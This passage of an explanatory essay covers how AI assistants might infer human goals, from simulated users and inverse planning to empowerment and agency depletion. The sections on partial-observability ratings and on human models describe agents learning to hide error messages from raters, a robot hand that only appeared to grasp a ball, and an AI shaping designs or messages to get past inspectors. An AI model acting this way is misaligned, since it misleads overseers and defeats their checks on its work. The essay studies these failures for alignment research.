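| Clone with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the loss is the negative logarithm used for language models, the clone typically gave about 15 per cent probability to the action a person took, which is good when there are over 20,000 possible actions. The trial-and-error planner did worse than a random guess among all of them, so assuming that people pursue a goal efficiently gave terrible predictions. The clone predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, probably because its mistakes accumulated. The clone with search predicted nearly as well and built at close to human speed. Assistants trained with clones that used search also tended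 to work best with the other simulated people.

The assistant's design also mattered. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and uses these predictions to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with assistants that learned by trial and error with the same simulated person but had no separate prediction of the house to plan with. The best of these built 7 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. This is good evidence that representing the person's goal explicitly helps, though AssistanceZero also had the advantage of search during training.

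They also trained an assistant to copy an expert human helper. A simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with the copy and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real people rated the copy's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. The copy learned from only about nine sessions with the expert, so more data might have helped it. People particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person knocked out a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

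### Language models playing the user

Developers often test conversational AI assistants on simulated users, language models that play a customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, the simulated user receives a written goal, such as changing a flight, and talks to the agent until the matter is settled. These simulated users have explicit goals, but they don't behave much like people.

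Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose language models playing the customer, up to 77.8 per cent. GPT-4o's messages as the customer were polite 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for people, and short 1 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people.

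Simulated users also tend to volunteer too much information. A real customer might say only that she needs help with a return, while a simulated one gives a name, email address, order number and date of purchase. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. They tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulations were least reliable for speakers of African American and Indian English.

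A more capable model doesn't reliably fix this. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users, perhaps because they are trained to be clear and cooperative. The researchers trained models to imitate users, who often phrase requests badly and add details as they go. When one of these models played the user in conversations about coding and mathematics, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent.

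Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so errors in the simulation can affect the finished assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what people had written in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the instructed model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat model won 58 per cent.

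On a benchmark made from other WildChat conversations, the role-player did help a little. Its assistant beat the original 55 per cent of the time, or 61 per cent when the researchers gave the role-player real opening messages and a variety of personalities. The imitator's assistant won 68 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent with a larger imitator. A larger role-player brought little or no improvement. Both simulated users received the same kind of written goal, so the imitator's advantage came from learning how people pursue their goals in conversation.

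### How much data, and how familiar the situation

For ordinary chatbot use, then, a builder with plenty of recorded conversations can make a lot of progress by imitating them. It might also help to infer the thoughts and feelings behind people's words. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a person's beliefs, goals, values and emotions before writing the reply that person would give. Another language model judged how well the replies matched the real ones. Across six kinds of text, HumanLM scored 16.3 per cent higher on average than the best alternative, but the gain ranged from 36 per cent for book reviews to 4 per cent for chats with AI assistants. The scores were also low, averaging 13 out of 100.

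Attributed goals are more useful when the situation changes. Swamy and colleagues trained their models on the original driver, then tested them on the altered drivers without retraining. When the changes were small, both models still worked. With larger changes, such as a driver who planned only one step ahead, the goal model generally did better. In Minecraft, the assistant had to help build houses it had never seen, so it couldn't rely on memorized block positions.

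Similarly, an assistant that copies the woman's radiator settings will do well until she replaces the radiators with a heat pump, whereas one that models her goal of 20 degrees can still aim for that temperature afterwards. In her first week in a new house, when the assistant has hardly any records, even a rough guess at her goal will be better than a copy of her behaviour.

People's goals can also change. A customer may hear the price of a new coat and decide that she doesn't want it. Most simulated users can't show such a change. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real purchases, points out that simulated users like those in τ-bench can't decline the goal they are given.

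Developers are starting to let simulated users judge assistants as well as talk to them. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a simulated user rates each reply from its own point of view. Assistants trained on these ratings did better than those trained on an outside judge's verdicts, with much less computation. But Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users judge assistants more favorably than people do. Those run on GPT-5.1, for example, reported much more willingness to use the agent again than the human customers did.

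## Whether wants can be inferred from behaviour

Swamy and colleagues' robot inferred how much a driver cared about keeping to his lane or driving smoothly, and they could check the answer because they had programmed the driver. Nobody can check the answer this way for a real driver. Even an AI that predicted every turn of his wheel might not be able to infer what he wants without some rule connecting wants to actions.

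### From choices to wants

Inverse planning means inferring people's goals by asking which goals would make their actions sensible. The usual rule allows for mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(β·R(action))

R is the reward, or how much the person values what the action brings, and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this model Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics, and describes it as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning.

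Suppose cake is worth 1 to someone, fruit is worth 0, and β is 2. The rule gives cake a weight of e², or about 7.4, and fruit a weight of 1, so the person takes cake 88 per cent of the time.

An observer can also use the rule to infer what a person wants from what they choose. Suppose the observer knows that β is 2 and that the person values either cake or fruit at 1 and the other at 0, and initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. After seeing the person choose cake once, the observer should be 88 per cent confident that they prefer cake. If the person chooses cake on three days out of four, the confidence rises to 98 per cent. A rule that allowed no mistakes could not explain those four choices, because it would predict the same food every day.

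### A person who wants the opposite

Now let β be −2 and cake be worth −1. The weight for cake is exp(−2 × −1), which is e² again, so this person also takes cake 88 per cent of the time. They dislike cake, but they are so bad at getting what they want that they usually eat it. Observing more of their lunch choices would not reveal which description is right.

Some of the ambiguity in the rule is harmless. With β at 1 and cake worth 2, the choices are again the same, and an assistant would still serve cake. But with both signs reversed, an assistant would take the cake away, believing that this helped the person.

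Other rules share this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They modelled a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. Whatever an assistant does with this knowledge, the person might have a reward under which the assistant's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

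Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and found that it doesn't help. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in any sensible account of a person leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few characters to the program. In the building with 20 rooms, where a shared planner took 1,000 bits, a couple more bits would be enough to describe everyone as desperate to avoid the room they are walking to and always taking the route that serves them worst.

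Other bad explanations may be simpler than the sensible one. The woman in the cold room might want nothing and just behave as she does. Or she might want, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, in which case she has never made a mistake. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each of her biases, and those sizes are irregular. In one experiment, seeing an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the bad ones. Their results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

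McCarthy compared finding someone's beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions. The comparison fails for wants, because behaviour that fits one set of wants always fits the opposite set too, if we assume the person consistently acts against their own wants. The opposite set is the worst one an assistant could adopt, since it would then work against what the person actually wants.

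### What could settle the sign

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. One example would be "People usually like what they choose when they have time to think", which is enough to settle the case of the cake.

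A smoker who buys a packet every day and resolves every Sunday to quit has plenty of time to think, but that isn't enough to show whether she wants to smoke or quit. People also disagree about how to explain behaviour and which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and a study of a famous gambling puzzle in which people disagreed about the rational choice. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. A builder who writes normative assumptions into an AI therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use.

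Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to get the missing assumptions from resource rationality, the idea that people all have limited time and memory and use them fairly well. This idea explains some apparent failings as sensible ways to save effort, such as relying on habit when there is little time to plan. It also makes the reversed person implausible, because to pick the worst option reliably she would have to do all the planning and then use it against her own interests. And it gives more weight to what people choose after long thought, which seems right.

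This is probably the best reply to the problem of the sign, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it may work. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They objected in particular to explaining biases as good solutions to problems that people's ancestors faced, because this assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which is false of anyone who uses contraception.

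Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because talking is behaviour too and the proof covers it. A person with every sign reversed would also say that she loves cake. Speech does provide a vast record of people judging each other, such as by calling one purchase a lapse and another a treat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models have learned much of the meaning of words such as "helpful" from text like this, and that builders could put this knowledge inside a more structured model of how people decide. The text probably contains the shared assumptions, but the builder still has to choose to have the AI apply them, because an AI can predict that people will call something a lapse without treating it as one.

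In the comments on Steiner's 2019 post, one reader thought that learning from what people say they would do should be hardly any harder than learning from what they do. Steiner replied that this requires a single model of both speech and action, with some extra parts that Steiner didn't yet understand. Those parts matter most when what people say differs from what they do, as with the smoker.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

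Suppose a builder settles the sign of β and adopts the noisy-choice rule. The rule is only roughly true of people, so it matters whether a small error in it leads to a small error in the inferred wants. In the cake example, using the wrong positive value of β makes the inferred preference for cake over fruit too strong or too weak, but cake still ranks first.

Other errors are worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three standard models of choice can tolerate. The model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The noisy-choice rule and a close relative tolerate several kinds, but none of the three tolerates even a tiny mistake about how the world responds to actions, or about how much less the person values later rewards. However small the mistake, Skalse and Abate could not guarantee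 an error below 0.5 on their 0-to-1 scale of the gap between two rewards, and at that distance the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one.

An example with delayed rewards shows why. Suppose the woman values a reward that comes one step later at 95 per cent of its worth, but the modeller assumes 96 per cent. The modeller's inferred reward could include a gain of 960 points for each step she spends in the bedroom, followed by a loss of 1,000 points one step later. At 96 per cent, the later loss is worth exactly 960 points, so the two cancel and the modeller cannot tell from her behaviour whether they belong in her reward. At her real rate of 95 per cent, the loss is worth only 950, so each step in the bedroom appears to gain her 10 points. If being warm is worth 1 point, an assistant that plans with this reward and her real rate will try to keep her in the bedroom even when it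 is the coldest room in the house.

A learner that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to infer such payments. Skalse and Abate's theorems describe worst cases rather than typical ones, and one of them, about small changes in the observed behaviour, depends on people who care about almost nothing. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors but better models reduced them, so improving the model is worthwhile. Even so, a method's sensitivity to how delay is modelled is a problem, because all three standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, and a large body of research suggests that they don't.

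The person being modelled is often mistaken about how the world works. Suppose a woman wants 20 degrees but thinks a thermostat works like a tap, so she turns it to 28 to warm the room faster. A modeller who assumes she understands thermostats will conclude that she wants 28. To infer what temperature she wants, the modeller needs to know how she thinks the thermostat works.

### Ratings from people who see only part

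AI companies face the same problem when they train language models on human ratings. A rater compares two answers, or two records of an AI agent's work, and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that raters choose like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

G is the total value of each record to the rater, and the formula is the noisy-choice rule for two options. With β at 1, a rater who prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time values A 1 point more than B, and one who prefers A 88 per cent of the time values it 2 points more. If raters follow the formula and see everything that happened, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is all a developer needs to find the best behaviour.

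Raters often don't see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) replaced G in the formula with the value a rater expects, given what she saw:

expected value = Σ B(history | what she saw) × G(history)

B is the probability the rater assigns to each history that could have produced the record. One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because nobody will know to repair it. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance that the agent did nothing, so she values the log at −0.6. With β at 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 99 per cent of the time, although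 it is worse for her.

Training on her ratings will teach the agent to hide its errors unless she thinks that more than 83 per cent of empty logs conceal a failure. Only then does a log that shows an error look better to her than an empty one.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A rater who is too suspicious causes a different fault, overjustification. If a success with little in the log looks to her like no work at all, the agent learns to fill the log with details she would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time for advice about the next step. They proved that, when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an agent trained to do as well as possible on ratings but not on true value must show at least one of these faults. Neither definition requires the agent to intend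 to deceive.

People have approved of AI behaviour they didn't want because they misjudged it, and not only in toy examples. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it, so people approved. They also cite work in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

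The proposed remedy is to model what the rater believes and treat her rating as a judgment of what she thought had happened. Suppose working code is worth 3 points to her and a security hole is worth −5. She misses a hole in some working code and rates it 3. If she never notices a hole in any sample, her ratings fit a value of +5 for holes as well as −5, and training might produce an agent that adds them. But if she spots a hole in another piece of working code and rates it −2, a system with a correct record of what she noticed can subtract the 3 points for working code to get −5 for the hole. It can then mark down the hole she missed too. She can miss some faults as long as she sometimes catches each kind.

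Inferring what a rater wants from her ratings requires a record of what she noticed. If she gives a high rating to code with a hole in it, she may have missed the hole or she may like it. We can't tell which from her ratings alone, just as we can't tell from someone's choice of cake for lunch whether she loves cake or is bad at choosing what she wants. To estimate what a rater noticed, Lang and Forré suggest asking a language model to think about each sample as a typical rater would, or using an earlier and weaker version of the model, which might have the same blind spots as a person. They call the first idea speculative, and they did no experiments.

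Lang and colleagues tried a simpler version, with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in four cases. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the ratings were not enough to identify the best behaviour, even with the beliefs known.

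### What people make of their own wants

False beliefs and limited time can explain why people fail to get what they want, but not how someone can disown a want. For example, a smoker may buy cigarettes even though she knows what they do to her.

The commenter on Steiner's post who called for a model of introspection drew on an older exchange about what a simple robot "actually wants". There, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about the philosophy of AI, wrote that "our 'actual values' come from our being philosophers, not our being consequentialists." A consequentialist here is anything that chooses actions for their outcomes. If Wei Dai is right, inverse planning is the wrong way to find the smoker's values, because it models how she pursues outcomes, while her values depend on what she concludes when she thinks about them.

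A model of her introspection would need to include how she interprets her own feelings. Suppose she enjoys a cigarette and thinks the cause could be that smoking is part of a life she values, that she is dependent on nicotine, or both. Before taking the enjoyment into account, she gives each cause a 50 per cent chance, independently of the other, and she thinks either would be enough to produce it. The enjoyment then raises her estimate of the chance that she values smoking to 67 per cent. If a doctor tells her that she is certainly dependent, her estimate falls back to 50 per cent, because the dependence already accounts for the enjoyment. She may go on buying cigarettes exactly as before, so her purchases may not show that her interpretation has changed.

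Steiner doubted that a builder could find the part of a person that introspects. Dividing someone's thinking into parts is one more choice of description, and there are several ways to do it. People's reports about their values are also inconsistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions, and conclude that nobody can simply adopt a person's own assessment of how rational she is. The smoker's opinion of her smoking is good evidence about what she wants, but an assistant would be unwise to treat a single answer as final.

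Sometimes a person has no settled want to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who take up an art form so that they will come to appreciate it, and who don't yet have a taste for it that an observer could detect. Kanwal and Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people form many of their preferences through interaction, particularly with technology that adapts to them. They say builders should pay attention to how an assistant changes what people want over time, instead of treating preferences as fixed.

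An assistant that can change people's wants needs some basis for deciding which changes are acceptable, and meta-preferences seem indispensable for this. The smoker might welcome an assistant that argued her out of smoking and resent one that used flattery, and no record of her purchases would show the difference. The proof also applies to meta-preferences, since an observer has to infer them from behaviour too, and a planner with its signs reversed could reverse them as well. But meta-preferences let her supply some of the normative assumptions that the builder would otherwise have to choose for her.

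### Reasons and norms instead of preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. According to a research brief (IEAI, 2026), most AI systems deployed at scale are still built on the assumption that matching people's preferences is enough to match their values.

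Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake, and that AI should be aligned with norms suited to its role. They start from the claim that a preference contains little information. Suppose an assistant has learned that the woman prefers 18 degrees to 20. She might have chosen 18 to save money or to burn less gas. If gas becomes cheap, she will turn the heating back up in the first case but not in the second. The assistant can't predict which she will do from the preference alone, so it needs to know her reasons if it has to act in new situations.

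Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide a decision into three stages. A person judges each option by each thing she cares about, such as comfort, cost and the climate, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Sometimes she can't weigh them. In their example, someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent between them. A single number for each option can't represent this, and an assistant that uses such numbers will push her towards a choice she hasn't made.

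Explaining people by their preferences is also somewhat circular. In *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, a published conversation between two researchers, one of them complains that theorists infer an agent's preferences from its choices and then use those preferences to explain the same choices. Chomsky made the same complaint about Skinner's reinforcers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to her while helping her understand them, allow her values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others. They point out that training on ratings already works somewhat like this, since developers ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, not whether they would personally enjoy it.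 They accept that learning a reward is fine for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually happy to trade one value against another.

A defender of preferences can answer that a preference is what someone favours after considering everything that matters to her, so it already includes her reasons. On this view, an assistant should learn her reasons because they help to predict what she would prefer when gas gets cheaper, but the preference remains the target. This answer handles the heating case fairly well, but it is less helpful for the emigrant, who has considered everything and still has no preference.

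The defender has a stronger point about who is in charge. Suppose the woman decides to keep her house at 16 degrees, but under the agreed norms for assistants, 18 is the minimum for a healthy home. If the assistant is meant to follow those norms, it has a reason to overrule her in her own house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reply that a good assistant respects her autonomy, but to follow that norm, the assistant has to consider what she wants. They accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning how to help.

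Norms don't avoid the problem with evidence either. An AI has to learn what counts as helpful from people's judgements, and an empty log will mislead a rater who is asked whether an installation was helpful just as easily as one who is asked whether she liked it.

Norms can supply assumptions that behaviour can't. Watching a smoker for longer would not settle whether her purchases or her Sunday resolutions to quit should count for more. People can still agree on how an assistant should act despite this uncertainty. For example, they might agree that it should order cigarettes when she asks for them, but not suggest them on the Monday after a resolution.

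## Whether AI can be built without modelling what people want

An assistant that orders cigarettes when the smoker asks for them doesn't have to decide whether she really wants to smoke. Some researchers would like AI developers to avoid that decision altogether. If nobody can infer people's goals from their behaviour without extra assumptions, it may be better to build AI that does useful work with little or no model of those goals.

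### Keeping people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI that doesn't model people at all. They use "human model" broadly enough to include a network that predicts only whether someone would say yes to a plan.

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an AI designs a transport system for a new city. Before anyone builds it, people run the AI on made-up cities and inspect the designs. Suppose half of the designs are good, and the inspectors pass every good design and one bad design in ten. If the AI has learned about trains but not about inspectors, a design that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being good. But if the AI has also learned what convinces inspectors, and all its bad designs pass too, the chance stays at 50 per cent, so the inspection provides no information. They compare this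 to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of studying the subject. A high mark is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

Keeping people out of the model doesn't completely remove this problem. If engineers scrap every version whose designs look bad, they may end up with one whose faults are hard to see. But they select only once per version, whereas an AI that models people can look for convincing designs the whole time it runs.

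Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. If an AI can predict how the inspectors would react to any message, it can test thousands of messages on its model and send the one that gets the reaction it needs. A programming mistake could also be worse in such a system. Reversing a sign in a program that solves puzzles makes it solve them badly, but the same mistake in a program that represents what people want may make it work towards what they most want to avoid.

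Kumar and Garrabrant grant that their proposal has serious drawbacks. A transport system is for people, so its designer needs to know when they travel and how far they will walk. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them. An AI that only proves theorems is safer, but someone still has to work out how to use the theorems to improve people's lives. Human thinking may also be worth copying because it works. They conclude that builders should model people very well or not at all, and should choose early.

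The loss in performance now looks especially large. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows that a narrow technical system can work without a model of people. But the systems that produced the new proofs in optimisation were first trained to predict human text, so they had learned a great deal about people before they were rewarded for a proof. Avoiding human models also conflicts with some kinds of supervision. A proof checker's verdict contains almost no information about people, but if mathematicians comment on how the AI reasons, it learns from their comments how mathematicians judge reasoning.

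### Widening a person's options

Another approach is to help a person do more of whatever she might want. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure that suits this purpose, called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state that results:

empowerment = max I(action; resulting state)

I is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result, and the maximum is taken over all the ways she could choose her actions.

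Suppose a woman must leave a hall by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Her empowerment is 2 bits, because her choice picks one room out of four. If someone locks two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit. If every door instead led to a random room, she could still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment would be zero, because her choice would make no difference. An assistant that maximises her empowerment will unlock doors for her without asking which room she wants.

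The maximum is hard to calculate outside toy examples. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the information that a person's actual choices carry about later states. The assistant learns to estimate how likely each later state is, with and without knowing what the person just did. If a state is four times as likely given her action, that action gets 2 bits of credit for it. The assistant learns to act so that her actions get more credit.

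They tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, with a model trained to imitate human players in the person's role. The table shows the average score in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Assistant that widens options | Assistant that infers the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

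The assistant that widened options did best in all three kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. But the assistant that inferred the reward was hardly better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so beating it isn't very impressive. The experiments involved no real people.

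*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help programmers. Such assistants often suggest a useful line of code followed by a function the programmer doesn't want. The researchers wanted their assistant to stop before the programmer had a real decision to make. They cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of each was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 80 per cent and a probability of 95 per cent for each token, the suggestion stops after four tokens.

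A language model playing the programmer solved nearly three times as many hard problems, on average, with this assistant as with one trained on stretches chosen without regard to predictability. In a study with 18 people, the researchers also compared their assistant with an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens. Of the participants, 78 per cent said they would rather use the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the new assistant. Its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less.

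This assistant relies on a prediction of what the programmer will type, but has no model of her goals. When the prediction becomes unreliable, the assistant assumes she has something to decide. This shortcut is clever but not always right, since a variable's name can be hard to predict even when the choice hardly matters.

### What options are worth

Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward has a guaranteed minimum that rises with her empowerment. The proof assumes that she follows the noisy-choice rule used in inverse planning, that she can eventually reach every state, and that every pattern of likes and dislikes over those states is equally probable. The method doesn't infer her goals, but the guarantee depends on her having some and pursuing them fairly well.

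The assumption about likes and dislikes is false of people, who care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can cause. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either help her reach her goal or block all four goals and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, so she has eight choices at each of three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot helps her, only 13 different histories are possible, depending on which goal she reaches and when, which gives 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore give her the switches and block her goals.

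Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting the goals she could attain instead. Leaving out a discount for delay, and with the setting they recommend, their measure is:

power = log₂ Σ p(g)²

Here p(g) is the chance that she would attain goal g if she tried. Two rooms that she can always reach give 1 bit, while four rooms that she would reach only half the time give 0, because squaring the chances favours reliable options. The useless switches and an unlocked door that she would never find add nothing.

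To calculate p(g), the AI needs a list of goals that people might have and a model of how a person would pursue each one, including the mistakes she would make. It doesn't need any belief about which goal she has now. Heitzig and Potham suggest, as a hypothesis to explore, that this may be enough to make AI both safe and useful.

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having the child. The smoker might ask her assistant to throw away her cigarettes because she doesn't trust herself with them. An assistant that only counted her options would have a reason to refuse, even though she wants to give up the option to smoke.

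Widening one person's options can narrow another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants to empower one user in randomly generated grids that also contained a bystander. An assistant might clear the user's path by pushing a box into the bystander's path. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by giving more weight to people with little power when they combine everyone's power.

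### Reading an instruction

The simplest way to avoid guessing what a person wants is to let her say it each time. According to Chai and Railton, people mostly use AI agents this way now. A passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination and perhaps some constraints, and the taxi works out the steps.

Words are harder to follow than a number on a dial. Suppose the woman in the cold room says "turn it up a bit", and the assistant starts with equal probabilities that she wants 20 degrees or 25. If people who want 20 would say "a bit" 80 per cent of the time, and people who want 25 would say it 10 per cent of the time, the assistant should now assign an 89 per cent probability to her wanting 20. This is inverse planning applied to a sentence, so it still relies on the assumption that she chooses her words to get what she wants.

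The assistant also needs to know roughly what she believes, in case she thinks that setting a thermostat higher heats the room faster. She will leave out most of her constraints, such as not burning the furniture, because any person would take them for granted. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into an exact one without modelling people.

Still, this is a much smaller model than value learning requires. The assistant needs to know what people usually mean by their words and what almost everyone takes for granted, but not how its user would rank every possible future. It can ask when it is unsure.

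Under approval designs, the assistant asks the user more often. In the simplest version, it proposes a step and waits for a yes or no, so it can work without predicting her answer. But a self-driving taxi, for example, can't ask its passenger each time it needs to brake. To save the user's time, builders train the assistant to predict what she would approve of, which gives it a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. If it then chooses whatever she is most likely to approve of, her approval becomes a less independent check on its work.

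### When help changes the aims it serves

Designs that follow instructions take a person's aims as given. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object that an assistant can influence those aims, and that serving them faithfully may gradually weaken the person's ability to form new ones. They expect this even from a truthful AI that does not seek power, because people who want fewer and simpler things are easier to satisfy.

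They illustrate the danger with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options with equal average rewards. At first, the value she places on each option drifts at random, and she keeps choosing all four over 10,000 choices. Then the researchers add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most. Each recommendation raises the value she places on that option by one two-hundredth of the size of the random drift. By the end, she almost always chooses the same option.

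Such a small push matters because it always goes in the same direction. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value is typically only about 100 from where it started, because the steps mostly cancel. Over the same number of steps, pushes of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. However, the researchers built this feedback into the simulation by assuming that a recommendation makes an option more valuable to her, so the result only shows what would happen if people worked this way.

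*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that real conversations with current AI assistants carry a meaningful potential to disempower users, and warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage disempowerment. The paper also says assistants are likely to empower people greatly in many cases. It recommends user interviews and randomised trials to better understand what happens to people afterwards.

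Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should protect people's future goals separately from carrying out their present ones. They add up the value of all the goals open to a person, and apply a penalty factor to any goal that an action makes less valuable or harder to reach. This is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from outweighing the loss of another. But their formula multiplies the goal's remaining value by the factor, so the factor has no effect when an action leaves the goal with no value. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other. The new total is 12 whatever the penalty factor is, which is more than the original 10. Multiplying the amount lost by the factor instead would fix this. With a factor of 3, the loss of 5 would become a penalty of 15, which is more than the gain of 7, so the AI would leave both goals alone.

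A more serious difficulty is deciding which goals deserve protection. Mitelut and colleagues include only goals that promote well-being. They think AI systems will increasingly have to judge effects on people's agency, because people often feel in control when they aren't. An AI that makes such judgements could easily overrule the people whose agency it is meant to protect. Mitelut and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical starting point, which would at least let people choose the standard.

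### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats forming aims as part of control. It argues that most writing about losing control to AI leaves control undefined. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who wins the lottery without cheating didn't control the result, because the win was luck.

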